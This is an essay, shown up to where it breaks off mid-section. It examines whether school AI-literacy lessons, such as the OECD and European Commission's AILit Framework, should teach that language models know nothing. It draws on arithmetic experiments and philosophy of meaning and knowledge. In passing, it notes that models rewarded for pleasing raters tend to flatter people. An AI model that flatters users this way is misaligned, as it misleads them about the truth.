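# Should Public Education Teach That Language Models Know Nothing?

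## What are pupils being told about language models?

Language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. As pupils started using these chatbots, education authorities and universities began to write lessons about them. Many of those lessons teach that a language model only predicts patterns, so it does not really know or understand anything. Perhaps the most far-reaching version of this claim is in the AILit Framework, an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. The European Commission and the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the PISA school tests, launched it on 18 June 2026. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries had commented on the draft, according to Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*.

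The framework has 19 competences, each with expectations at a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level. The relevant one, Engage with AI 2, covers how to describe AI without spreading misconceptions. At the basic level, pupils should know that AI is a non-human tool that "lacks authentic context or understanding" and that its outputs come from patterns in data. In the suggested exercise, a teacher introduces phrases such as "AI thinks" and "AI understands", and the class works out which mislead and why. Intermediate learners make a poster or podcast that counters a common myth, such as "AI understands like humans" or "AI is always correct". Advanced learners explain how AI systems work in language "that does not attribute human traits or abilities".

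Numbered knowledge statements, with references, support the competences. According to statement 1.3, generative AI uses probabilities to produce its outputs but "lacks authentic human understanding and intent". It cites Bender and colleagues (2021), the source of the phrase "stochastic parrot", and Ng and colleagues (2021), on AI literacy. According to statement 3.1, AI can recognise patterns, automate tasks and create content but "lacks emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking, context and originality", although its outputs simulate them. It cites Burrell (2016), Heintz (2022), Huckins (2023) and Weidinger and colleagues (2021). The newest of these six works is from 2023, and four date from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so a teacher who follows the references will find nothing about the models that pupils now use.

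Both statements deny understanding without mentioning knowledge, and statement 1.3 denies only *human* understanding. The no-knowledge claim, that language models know nothing, has a strong form, which denies them all knowledge, and a weak form, which denies only human-like understanding. The AILit Framework contains the weak form. The word "human" was added after the review draft, the OECD and European Commission's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2025), where the same statement ended "lacks authentic understanding and intent". But the basic expectation still omits "human", and a box in the German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), describes AI systems as working "ohne Bewusstsein, Verständnis oder Absicht" (without awareness, understanding or intent), with no qualification. A teacher could cite the framework for either version.

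The AILit Framework is not binding, but it will influence PISA, which measures how well 15-year-olds can use their reading, mathematics and science. PISA also has an "innovative" domain, which Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029* says will be Media and AI Literacy in 2029. More than 90 countries and economies are taking part, according to ACER's *Media releases* (2026). In the first draft of the test's design, *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026) write that the framework "helps to inform the AI competences" in the assessment. It is less clear how much of the framework's sentence about understanding the test will cover. Piacentini (2025), in *Shaping Future Success*, describes an hour of tasks in which pupils might judge the credibility of content or spot media that an AI system made or altered. The test leaves out deeper thinking about training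 data and design choices, because a survey on this scale cannot easily capture it. On that description, the test will mainly measure whether pupils check what they see, and much less what they believe a language model is.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network trained on text to assign probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given "The capital of France is", the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.9 for "Paris" and very small values for tens of thousands of others. The software around the model picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times to produce a long answer.

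A language model turns input into probabilities using its weights, billions of numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through a large body of text and at each point assigns a probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is $-\log p$, which is about 0.1 if the model gave that token 90% and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts all the weights in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Nobody enters facts by hand, and the finished model has no library of texts to consult, so whatever it retains from the text is in the weights.

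A model that has only been pretrained continues documents, so it may well follow an exam question with another exam question. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it on example dialogues, then have it generate answers and reward those that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as tests for a program. The model still outputs probabilities for the next token, but training has shifted them towards tokens that lead to rewarded answers, so they no longer estimate how an existing document would continue.

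Chatbot products add tools to the model. The software can send the model's query to a search engine and put the results into the model's input, or run code the model has written. If a chatbot correctly reports last night's football score, the score came from a web page, not from the model's weights.

Most of this is somewhere in the AILit Framework. Statement 1.1 mentions weights, and statement 2.4 mentions reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. But only one of the 19 competences draws on statement 2.4, and it belongs to Shape AI, the domain for which schools may need extra time and support. Pupils at the basic level are taught about "patterns of data" but not about rewards. In the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), advanced learners practise explanations that focus on "programmed processes rather than human qualities".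 That phrase is unfortunate because people program the training procedure, but no one programs what the weights end up doing.

### Four claims that travel together

A typical lesson combines four claims: language models work by predicting tokens, they know nothing, they understand nothing, and they are indifferent to truth.

Apart from the complication about post-training, nobody disputes that a language model works by predicting tokens. The claim that it knows nothing is about whether anything inside it amounts to knowing, for example, that Paris is the capital of France. That claim needs its own argument, because the fact that a model predicts tokens doesn't settle whether it knows anything. Understanding usually requires more than knowledge. A pupil can know that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain without knowing why, so someone could accept that a model knows many facts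 and still deny that it understands them.

Indifference to truth concerns a speaker's aims, so a well-informed speaker can still be indifferent to it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* uses "bullshit" to mean talk whose speaker does not care whether it is true. A car salesman who knows every fault in the engine but says whatever will close the deal fits this definition. So a teacher who shows the class a phone's autocomplete illustrates the claim about mechanism but does not yet give any reason to accept the other three claims.

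The best-known slogan for these claims is "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. Bergstrom and West, in *Teaching with Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, credit it to Emily Bender and colleagues, whose 2021 paper warned about the costs and biases of ever larger language models. Bender and her colleagues used the term for a system that strings pieces of language together according to how such pieces usually combine, without reference to what they mean. Their argument is about meaning, and so about understanding. They did not test whether a model had stored any facts, and their paper appeared before chatbots with post-training reached the public.

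The same guide suggests that instructors also try a metaphor from the writer Ted Chiang, who in 2023 compared a language model to a lossy compression of the internet. This is hard to reconcile with the parrot metaphor, because a blurred copy of an encyclopedia still contains much of its information, while a parrot has only the sounds of the words it repeats.

The wording in materials for university teachers shifts between the weak form and the strong one. *The Value of Skepticism in the Age of AI*, published by Ithaka S+R, a research organisation that advises universities, distinguishes predicting a likely next word from knowing something "in the traditional, cognitive sense". This is the weak form, since it leaves room for knowing in some other sense, and the technical description is acknowledged in a footnote to be a simplification. A few paragraphs later, instructors read that they should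 treat the model as a collaborator that "perhaps thinks it knows more than it does", which is the kind of phrase that pupils doing Engage with AI 2 are supposed to catch. They also read that this collaborator cannot admit ignorance, but current chatbots do say "I don't know", though not always when they should.

The University of Notre Dame's *AI for Teaching and Learning* comes much closer to the strong form, telling instructors that generative AI "can't think, and can't distinguish between fact and fiction, right and wrong". If a system cannot tell fact from fiction at all, it is hard to see how it could know any facts. This claim can at least be tested. The accompanying classroom advice is milder. The university wants teachers to encourage use of the tools, expose their limits and have students fact-check the output.

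### A course with a record of its corrections

The fullest case made for learners that language models know nothing is the web course *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?* The title uses "bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist, and Jevin West, an information scientist, both at the University of Washington, put the course online in February 2025, free for schools, colleges and universities. They call it a humanities course. They mostly leave out the engineering and teach when and why to use a language model, and above all why not to.

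*Autocomplete in Overdrive*, Bergstrom and West's first lesson, opens by asking the learner to complete a sentence about a horse and a cow who have eaten their fill of grass and return home to the blank. Most people say "barn", and so does ChatGPT. The lesson concludes that language models are fundamentally autocomplete systems, far more powerful than the one on a phone but similar in principle. It adds that they don't reason the way people do and that they lack both an embodied understanding of the world and "a fundamental sense of truth and falsehood".

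The course is valuable as evidence because Bergstrom and West's *Changelog* (2025) lists, with dates, each place where they have backed off a claim, changed their minds or added something because the technology had developed.

Bergstrom and West first weakened their claims in the month of the launch. Lesson 1 had originally stated that language models don't engage in logical reasoning. Readers objected that some newer models work through a chain of intermediate steps before answering, which one could fairly call a form of logical reasoning. Bergstrom and West considered defining reasoning in a way that excluded these models, but decided the point wasn't worth fighting over. On 13 February 2025 they changed the sentence to a weaker denial, "They don't reason the way that people do."

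In September 2025 the course revised its passage on the Turing test, in which a human judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and has to say which is which. The course had compared language models with Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*, and had said that they "may beat Data to the prize". After two years of experiments by the researchers Jones and Bergen, it changed this to "LLMs got there first". The *Changelog* adds that the sessions lasted five minutes and the judges were not experts.

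Then, on 18 April 2026, the authors addressed the autocomplete claim itself in a passage added to Lesson 1. It explains that if language models were "merely text prediction systems" they could not simulate conversation so well, and that a second stage of training, reinforcement learning with human feedback, teaches them what people want to hear. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT that way from its release in 2022, so for fourteen months the course had left out a step that was already in use. The authors also usefully warn that a model rewarded for pleasing people will tend to flatter them.

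Other entries record new abilities. In March 2025 Bergstrom and West added that models can now search the web and cite sources. They also added a study in which chatbots gave wrong or non-existent sources between 37% (Perplexity) and 94% (Grok) of the time. A month later they spent an afternoon asking an OpenAI model to work out where photographs were taken. It placed one twilight street scene at a particular corner in Seattle, using a licence plate, part of a street sign and an apartment tower in the distance. They called this "pretty amazing" and also rather frightening, since an authoritarian government could use it.

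Some passages still haven't been corrected. The summary box at the end of Lesson 1 warns learners not to think that language models "are capable of logical reasoning", and Bergstrom and West still write in *Turing Tests and Bullshit Benchmarks* that models can't think problems through logically. A student who reads only the box therefore learns a claim that the authors gave up in the first month. Lesson 1 now describes post-training, but further down the page it still describes a model as guessing what words would have followed "if your question had been in its training data". That fits a model that has only been pretrained, not the chatbot on the student's phone.

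Much of the original denial remains unqualified. In *No, They Aren't Doing That*, Bergstrom and West write that language models are not conscious, have no wishes, desires or theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and want), and cannot report how or why they do what they do. The Turing test lesson still describes them as producing plausible text "without any underlying comprehension". In August 2026, Bergstrom and West extended a passage that had called a language model the wrong sort of agent to have thoughts, so that it now covers feelings as well.

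On 23 February 2025, ten days after the retreat on logical reasoning, the course added a paragraph that went further than the original text. It describes news stories written by language models that attributed invented quotations to real people, and calls this unsurprising in a system with "no underlying factual model". This is the closest the course comes to the strong form of the no-knowledge claim, and no later entry in the *Changelog* softens it.

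Bergstrom and West have made concessions mostly about what models visibly do, where any reader with a chatbot could produce a counterexample. They have kept their position on consciousness and desire, which no quiz can settle and where caution is reasonable. But saying that a model has no sense of truth and falsehood, or no factual model, is different from saying it has no feelings. Researchers can check the first two claims by looking inside a model, because they concern what information the weights hold and how the system uses it.

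### What teachers want to prevent

Teachers usually repeat these sentences to make pupils less ready to believe chatbots, not out of an interest in the theory of knowledge. *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI*, an Associated Press story from August (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), describes a training session in Charleston, South Carolina, where the instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, asked an AI tool for a map of the world. The map labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa". The teachers gasped and laughed. Bickerstaff, whose organisation AI for Education helps school districts write AI policies, recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants pupils "not to over trust these tools".

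The map is excellent for discouraging blind trust in language models, but it is weak evidence about their knowledge, because drawing legible labels in the right places is a different task from answering questions about geography. A pupil who asks a model "Which country lies directly west of Egypt?" will almost certainly get the correct answer, Libya.

The course that Charleston's middle and high school students take comes closer to addressing the real danger. It describes a student who asks a chatbot for help with a research paper and gets made-up studies, presented with complete assurance, and it teaches students to verify every factual claim. The district had found in focus groups that students were already using AI everywhere, almost entirely without guidance. Gecker and Bynum count 37 states with official guidance on AI that schools can use. South Carolina has none, so Charleston wrote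 its own. In Utah, the state's AI education specialist led training for more than 7,000 teachers in a year, nearly a third of the public school workforce. The training begins with how AI works so that teachers can make sense of bias and invented facts. Ray Knauer, a Charleston high school teacher, wants to avoid scaring students away from AI without encouraging them to run to it.

The worry extends beyond wrong homework answers to companionship, the main subject of the German box containing the unqualified denial of understanding. In it, the OECD and European Union cite a survey in which 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion, and some had discussed something serious with the software instead of a person. They want to prevent excessive trust and correct the beliefs that AI knows everything, gives suitable advice in every situation and can have a real relationship with its user. Those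 beliefs are false, and a teacher who sees a 13-year-old acting on them has good reason to be blunt.

It is less obvious what the blunt sentence should be. Kristina Yamada, a digital technology specialist at Utah's board of education, suggests telling younger children: "People can lie. A program can lie. A robot can lie." Bergstrom and West would tell pupils that the program bullshits, and Notre Dame explains that it can't tell fact from fiction. Each explanation leads to the same advice, to check the answer. But a liar has to know the truth, or at least think they do, a bullshitter may or may not know it, and something that can't tell fact from fiction doesn't know it.

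## If a model predicts the next word, does it follow that it knows nothing?

Lessons that deny language models any knowledge nearly always give the same reason, which is that a model only predicts the next word. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token.
2. A system trained to predict tokens can contain nothing but statistics about which words tend to follow which.
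3. Statistics about words are not knowledge.
4. Therefore a language model knows nothing.

The first premise is true of pretraining, and the third is at least plausible if "statistics" means something like a table of how often "barn" comes after "home to the". Lessons rarely state the second, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because the goal of training doesn't determine what training produces. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, Millière and Buckner (2026) call the step from "trained to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens" the redescription fallacy. They argue that people who take this step forget about post-training and treat the goal that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

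The second premise probably seems obvious because people picture a predictor as a huge store of text. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine, "Blockhead", in 1981. It looks up whatever the user types in a database of all possible conversations and prints the reply listed there. Nobody who had seen the database would call Blockhead intelligent. Language models do memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they can memorise only a limited amount and that they also write text found nowhere in their training data.

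### A test with ten-digit numbers

Arithmetic is a good place to test the missing premise, because anyone can count the possible questions. There are $9 \times 10^9$ ten-digit numbers, so the number of ordered pairs is

$$(9 \times 10^9)^2 = 8.1 \times 10^{19}.$$

Developers pretrain models on trillions of words. Even if a collection had ten trillion words, and each word were replaced with a different sum of two ten-digit numbers and its answer, it would cover only about one in eight million possible pairs. If someone picked 100 pairs at random, the chance that the collection contained any of them would be about 1 in 80,000. Guessing wouldn't help either, since the answers have ten or eleven digits. So a model that gets even a few such sums right must be working them out.

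Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, ran this kind of test at Google. They drew 100 random pairs of numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked seven models for just the answer. Only one model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, could run code. The others got worse as the numbers grew, and at 20 digits most of them were making a noticeable number of mistakes. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports scores for addition, based on the first 15 significant digits of each answer. GPT-5 scored 98.4% with maximal reasoning and 76.6% with minimal reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.0% and 82.2%.

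Those models are from 2025, and newer ones seem to do better. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got 35 out of 35 multiplications right, up to nine digits by nine. This is weaker evidence that the models aren't recalling answers, though, because 987,654,321 × 123,456,789 is the sort of product people post online. A class repeating the experiment should use random numbers and check that the chatbot has no calculator, because commercial models often use a tool for larger calculations (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, *Close enough?*, 2026).

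The mistakes are at least as informative as the scores. Bie and colleagues found that most of them were of two kinds. In one, the model shifted a number sideways before adding, like a child who lines up the columns badly. In the other, it carried a one from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from a column that added up to 10. Together these account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Mistakes particularly at columns that add up to 9 or 10 are what we would expect from a model that adds badly, not from one that looks up stored answers.

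Bie and colleagues also give a formula for the carrying errors. If a model slips with probability $p$ at each of these borderline columns, and a sum has $n$ of them, the chance of a correct answer is $(1-p)^n$. About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a ten-digit sum has about two and a 75-digit sum about fifteen. With a slip rate of 2%, a model would get 96% of the ten-digit sums right but only 74% of the 75-digit ones. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that treating the errors at each token as independent fits their data badly. They think that small inaccuracies build up over a long input until one of them makes the answer wrong. The two accounts differ on the mathematics, but both describe the model as carrying out a procedure with some noise.

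Evidence from inside a model supports this. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers. They could read a column's sum and carry from the model's internal activity, and when they raised or lowered the carry signal, the digit the model wrote changed.

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) conclude that models match patterns and have not learned the rules of addition. They tested 12 models that got between 73.8% and 99.8% of ordinary additions right. When symbols replaced the digits, none got more than 7.5%. In up to 20% of cases, the models also broke the rule that A + B equals B + A. This is good evidence that what the models learned is tied to the digits 0 to 9 and is not a general understanding of addition. A pupil who could add 47 and 38, but not when symbols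 replaced the digits, would also have a gap in their understanding. But the patterns can't be stored sums, for the reason already given, so matching them must let the models answer new questions correctly, which is more than the second premise allows.

A model that outputs only the next token can still carry out a real procedure to produce it. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent wrote an addition procedure into the weights of two small models. Before that, the larger model solved 15% of 15-digit sums and none of the 20-digit ones, even when it could write out its working. Afterwards, both models got every test sum right at all 30 lengths tested, still producing their answers one token at a time. Because the agent wrote the procedure in, the experiment doesn't show that training the models to predict the next token would have taught it to them.

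So the second premise is false, and the argument from prediction fails. That doesn't show that models know things. A pocket calculator adds ten-digit numbers perfectly, but hardly anyone would say that it knows arithmetic. Its correct sums are evidence that it computes, and whether computation amounts to knowing a fact depends on what knowledge requires.

### What training aims at and what it produces

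The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more general reply in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He thinks that people who call a model "just" a predictor are confusing levels of description. Evolution shaped human beings for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a maths problem is thinking about maths. According to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting when it is wrong. A person is therefore roughly a next-sensation predictor in the same sense that a model is a next-token predictor. A person who fits that description can still be carrying the one in an addition problem, and the model may be doing the same.

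This argument works well against the second premise, and would even if predictive coding turned out to be a poor theory of the brain, because the comparison with evolution is enough. But it can't establish that a model thinks or knows anything, since the same evolutionary process that produced people also produced moss, which doesn't think. Alexander goes further than the analogy allows when he writes that the structures inside people and AIs both look like "good, normal thinking". We would have to examine a particular system to find out whether its structures do.

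The journalist Kelsey Piper focuses instead on how models are trained in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published the same month in The Argument. She asked GPT-2, an old model with no post-training, who was president in 1880. It continued her sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", then made up more text in the style of a history textbook. A current chatbot answers the question because it has been through post-training, so Piper argues that "next-token predictor" describes only the first stage of its training.

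In pretraining, the right next token is the one that appears in an existing document. When a developer instead rewards a model for writing a program that passes its tests, no such document exists, because the model writes the program itself. Two quite different programs can both earn the full reward. Calling the model's output a prediction is then a bit like saying that a chess player predicts her next move rather than chooses it.

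Another of Piper's arguments is weaker. She asks how a chatbot can write surprising, improbable text on request if it can only produce the most likely next token. But the request is part of the input, and surprising text is the likely continuation after "write something surprising", so a pure predictor could do this too.

People who still call models predictors have some decent replies. A commenter on Piper's article wrote that models are next-token predictors at every stage, that post-training only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that almost all the information was already in the model before post-training. The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue similarly in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models learn to predict tokens "from start to finish", and that human feedback only decides which completion counts as correct. This description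 fits training on example dialogues, where there is a text to match, but not training by reward, where nobody supplies a correct completion.

The reader's point about information is harder to dismiss. Schüle (2024) argues in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that post-training mostly steers a model's output and leaves its internal representations, and so its core abilities with meaning, largely unchanged. As evidence he cites earlier GPT models, which had similar abilities before developers added this stage. Developers have since come to rely much more on rewards for checkable tasks, so "largely" may no longer be right. But if he is right, and a model picks up most of its facts in pretraining, then the case for knowledge shouldn't rest on post-training alone. Plain next-token prediction would also have been enough to produce those abilities, contrary to what the second premise would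 lead one to expect. People can still call a chatbot a "predictor", but that isn't a reason to think it ignorant.

### The argument from meaning

A better argument for the claim that models know nothing doesn't depend on prediction. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France requires a thought or sentence about Paris. If nothing connects the word "Paris" in a model to the city, the model can't know anything about the city, however sophisticated its calculations are.

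The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese could follow entries to other entries forever without finding out what any word is about. Harnad concluded that at least some symbols need a connection to the world that doesn't go through other symbols. A model trained only on text seems to have no such connection.

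In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It manages small talk, but one day the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon with only some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what a speaker uses them to communicate.

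The story has turned out to be a poor forecast of what models would be able to do. A current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears and sticks, partly because its training text covers far more than two people's messages. Bender and Koller could reply that a good answer wouldn't prove that the octopus understood. That may be so, but then the bear is no longer a test, because we couldn't learn anything about meaning from either a good answer or a bad one. Harnad's point that some link to the world is necessary still stands, and the dispute is about what kind of link is enough.

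Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the most detailed case that language models' outputs have no meaning. They hold that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had the right kind of intentions, and that language models don't have such intentions. In their main example, a woman called Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the flying mammal, when everyone else can see a cricket bat. Most people would judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention fixed which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners would naturally have taken her to mean a cricket bat.

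The example makes a good case that intentions matter when people use ambiguous words, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim about models is weaker. They write that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about, so nothing inside the model could determine which kind is meant. The numbers are the same only at the first step. As Millière and Buckner explain, the model starts with a generic list of numbers for each token and then refines it, layer by layer, using the surrounding words. Schüle gives the example of "play", which a model represents differently in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". So models do distinguish the two kinds of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that distinguishing them isn't the same as referring to either, and they have a better argument for that.

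One argument starts from an imagined community whose language looks exactly like English on the page but whose words mean very different things. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on English. On this argument, the model therefore responds to patterns in the text and not to its meaning. One might doubt that two such communities could write the same books, since what people write depends heavily on what is around them. But even if they could, the same reasoning would imply that people's words are meaningless too. In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that a different substance fills its lakes and taps. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on the other planet could have matching thoughts when they said "water", and yet be talking about different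 substances. Most philosophers concluded that part of what fixes the word's meaning lies outside the speaker's head, not that the word meant nothing when either of them said it.

This idea, called externalism, is the basis of the main reply to the argument from meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), whom Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote at length, tell a similar story. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats it to her teacher. She has never met Peano, and the only thing she believes about him is false, because Gödel proved it. Yet her claim is still about Peano, which is why it is false. It is about him because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models also take in words with a history of use, and that this history connects the words to things.

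Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name takes an intention to go on using it for the same thing. In an example from Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides that it would suit a pet aardvark has not referred to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that an intention may be necessary, but think it must be minimal, since few speakers could describe it. They see no clear argument that models can have it, or that they can't. Other philosophers don't require an intention. Millière and Buckner report that Koch (2025) thinks a model's design serves the same purpose, because it ties the model's use of a word to past use, and that Pepp (2025) thinks mechanical repetition is enough.

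The externalists seem to have the stronger argument about names and ordinary nouns, but Lucy refers to Peano without knowing anything about him. If a model's word "Paris" refers to Paris in the same way, then the model can make true and false statements about the city, but whether it *knows* any of the true ones is still open. So the appeal to community use rebuts only the claim that models can't know anything because their words are about nothing.

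Another reply starts from the fact that many words don't name things we can point at. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), whom Millière and Buckner discuss, give the examples "justice" and "perpetual motion machine". On their view, a word gets its meaning from its role in a web of related ideas, and text is full of evidence about that web. This account fits "and" and "therefore" quite well, but it doesn't solve Harnad's dictionary problem for "stick", since a web of words might describe many worlds equally well.

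Bender and Koller's argument concerns systems trained only on the form of language, so it doesn't cover a model that has learned from photographs as well as captions. It also doesn't fit very well with what chatbots now do. Piper was using Claude to modify a computer game, and when the game crashed she told it that there was a screenshot of the error on her desktop. Claude found the image, read the message and changed the code, and the game ran. Her words led to an action that could be checked against the world, or at least against the computer.

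Millière and Buckner, however, don't think images or a body are crucial. They set out a view from Mollo and Millière (2025) on which neither is necessary or sufficient for representing the world. Pictures might not be enough because a camera image also reaches the model as numbers, and learning which numbers go with which captions could be just one more set of patterns. On this view, representing the world depends on whether training selected the model's internal states for getting the world right. Pretraining rewards matching a text, whether or not it is true, but post-training can reward factual accuracy, and then some states survive because they track how things are. The model is already connected to the world because people who live in it wrote the training text.

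This is the most promising answer to the grounding problem because it explains how a state inside a model could be wrong about something, which a mere echo of the training text could not be. It also implies that whether a model's words are grounded depends on how it was trained, which varies by subject. Training selects strongly for accuracy when a developer rewards programs that run or sums that are correct. But if human raters choose the answer they like best, answers can be rewarded for pleasing them, so there is less reason to think that training has connected the model's words to the facts.

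Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject all of this, but even they think a reader can often learn something true from a chatbot's answer. They compare the answer to a trail that an ant happens to leave in the sand in the shape of an English sentence. The reader supplies the meaning. If they are right, a pupil who asks which mammals can fly and reads that bats can has learned a fact about bats from a sentence that wasn't about bats. Their position is consistent, but it is a controversial theory of meaning, and a teacher can't infer it from the fact that the model was predicting the next word.

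## What would it take for a model to know a fact?

A calculator adds correctly without knowing any arithmetic, so knowing a fact must take more than giving the right answer. Philosophers disagree about what else it takes. A model could know a fact under one theory but not under another, so a teacher who tells a class that models know nothing is relying on a particular theory, probably without realizing it.

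"Paris is the capital of France" is a convenient test. A single known fact would refute the strong form of the no-knowledge claim, and if a model knows any fact about the world, it surely knows this one. The question is only about knowing *that* something is so, which is different from knowing how to ride a bicycle or knowing a city from having lived there. A model has never been to Paris, so it doesn't know the city as a Parisian does. Neither does a pupil in Ohio who has only read about it, but that pupil can still know that Paris is the capital of France.

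### Justified true belief

On the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. Someone knows a proposition $p$ if and only if $p$ is true, they believe $p$, and they are justified in believing it, roughly meaning they have good grounds. An actor who says "Paris is the capital of France" on stage may not believe it. A quiz contestant who picks Paris with her eyes shut has no grounds for her answer.

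In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) apply this analysis to language models and conclude that the models lack belief, justification and truth. They argue that crediting a model with human-like knowledge is a category mistake, like asking how much Tuesday weighs.

They seem to be wrong about truth. They object that training optimises models for predictive accuracy instead of truth, and that developers can train models to treat falsehoods as true. But the truth condition depends on the facts about France, not on the model, so a model that answers "Paris" meets it because Paris is the capital. Parents could bring up a child to believe that the capital is Lyon, but nobody would infer from this that other children don't know it is Paris.

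Justification is harder. Krzanowski and Lipińska want reasons that rationally support a belief. A model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but they object that this text outlines how the answer came about, not why it is correct. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues are more permissive in *Defining Knowledge* (2024), suggesting that a model's justification could be a link back to the training texts that support its answer, a series of correct reasoning steps, a citation, or a probability from a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose confidence matches its accuracy.

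The Paris example seems to count against the stricter standard. Most adults can't remember where they learned that Paris is the capital of France, and if asked for their reasons would probably say that everybody knows it. If they are justified, it is presumably because they got the fact from decent sources and have met nothing that contradicts it. A model got it from a great many texts by people who knew it. Anyone who thinks this is good enough for the adult but not for the model needs a further argument. In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that chatbots have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) also hold that models have evidence that justifies their beliefs.

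The remaining condition is belief. Krzanowski and Lipińska follow a tradition that treats belief as a mental state, "thinking with assent", that only people and some animals have. If they are right, models know nothing according to nearly every theory of knowledge, and the details of justification hardly matter.

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that justified true belief isn't enough for knowledge. In a well-known example of this kind, John sees what he takes to be a sheep in a field, so he believes there is a sheep in the field. The animal he sees is a dog, but there is a real sheep in the field, out of his sight. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he is right only by luck.

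A model could be in the same position. Suppose only one web page in its training data gave the population of a small French village. The page looked like an official record, but its author had made up the number, which happened to be correct. A model that repeats the number is right by luck. A model that names Paris as the capital of France is not, because thousands of writers independently call Paris the capital, and they do so because it is. Gettier's objection is therefore a reason to think that models, like people, don't know some of the truths they can state, but not that they know none of them.

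### Reliability, ability and motive

Alvin Goldman and others responded to such problems by dropping the demand that a knower be able to give reasons. According to reliabilism, a true belief is knowledge, or is justified, if it came from a process that usually yields truths. A toddler who sees a dog knows that there is a dog, though she couldn't defend the claim. Krzanowski and Lipińska accept that reliabilism allows for knowledge in animals and machines, but they leave alternatives to the traditional analysis out of their argument, so their conclusion is much narrower than "models know nothing".

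A reliabilist has to say which process produced the answer. Current models almost never get the capital of a well-known country wrong, but chatbots often got sources wrong in the study that Bergstrom and West added to their course. If the process is "answering questions", it covers both tasks, and its reliability isn't obvious. Philosophers call the question of how broadly to define the process the generality problem. It arises for people too, since the same eyes are reliable at noon and unreliable in fog. The natural response is to pick a fairly narrow process, in which case a model could know capitals without knowing citations.

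Robert Nozick proposed a related test in 1981. A person's true belief is knowledge if it tracks the truth, which means, among other things, that they wouldn't hold it if it were false. If the French government had moved permanently to Lyon in 1950, nearly every text would give Lyon as the capital, and a model trained on those texts would answer "Lyon". So the model's answer depends on the fact, through the people who wrote about it. If the government moved tomorrow, the weights would still produce "Paris" until the developer retrained the model, but a scientist spending the winter in Antarctica without a radio would make the same mistake.

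Virtue epistemologists think that a person knows something only if they deserve credit for being right about it. Linda Zagzebski illustrates this with a judge who follows an impeccable procedure but unknowingly relies on fabricated evidence and finds an innocent man guilty. Somebody then secretly swaps him for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man. The result is right because of the swap, not because the judge did everything well.

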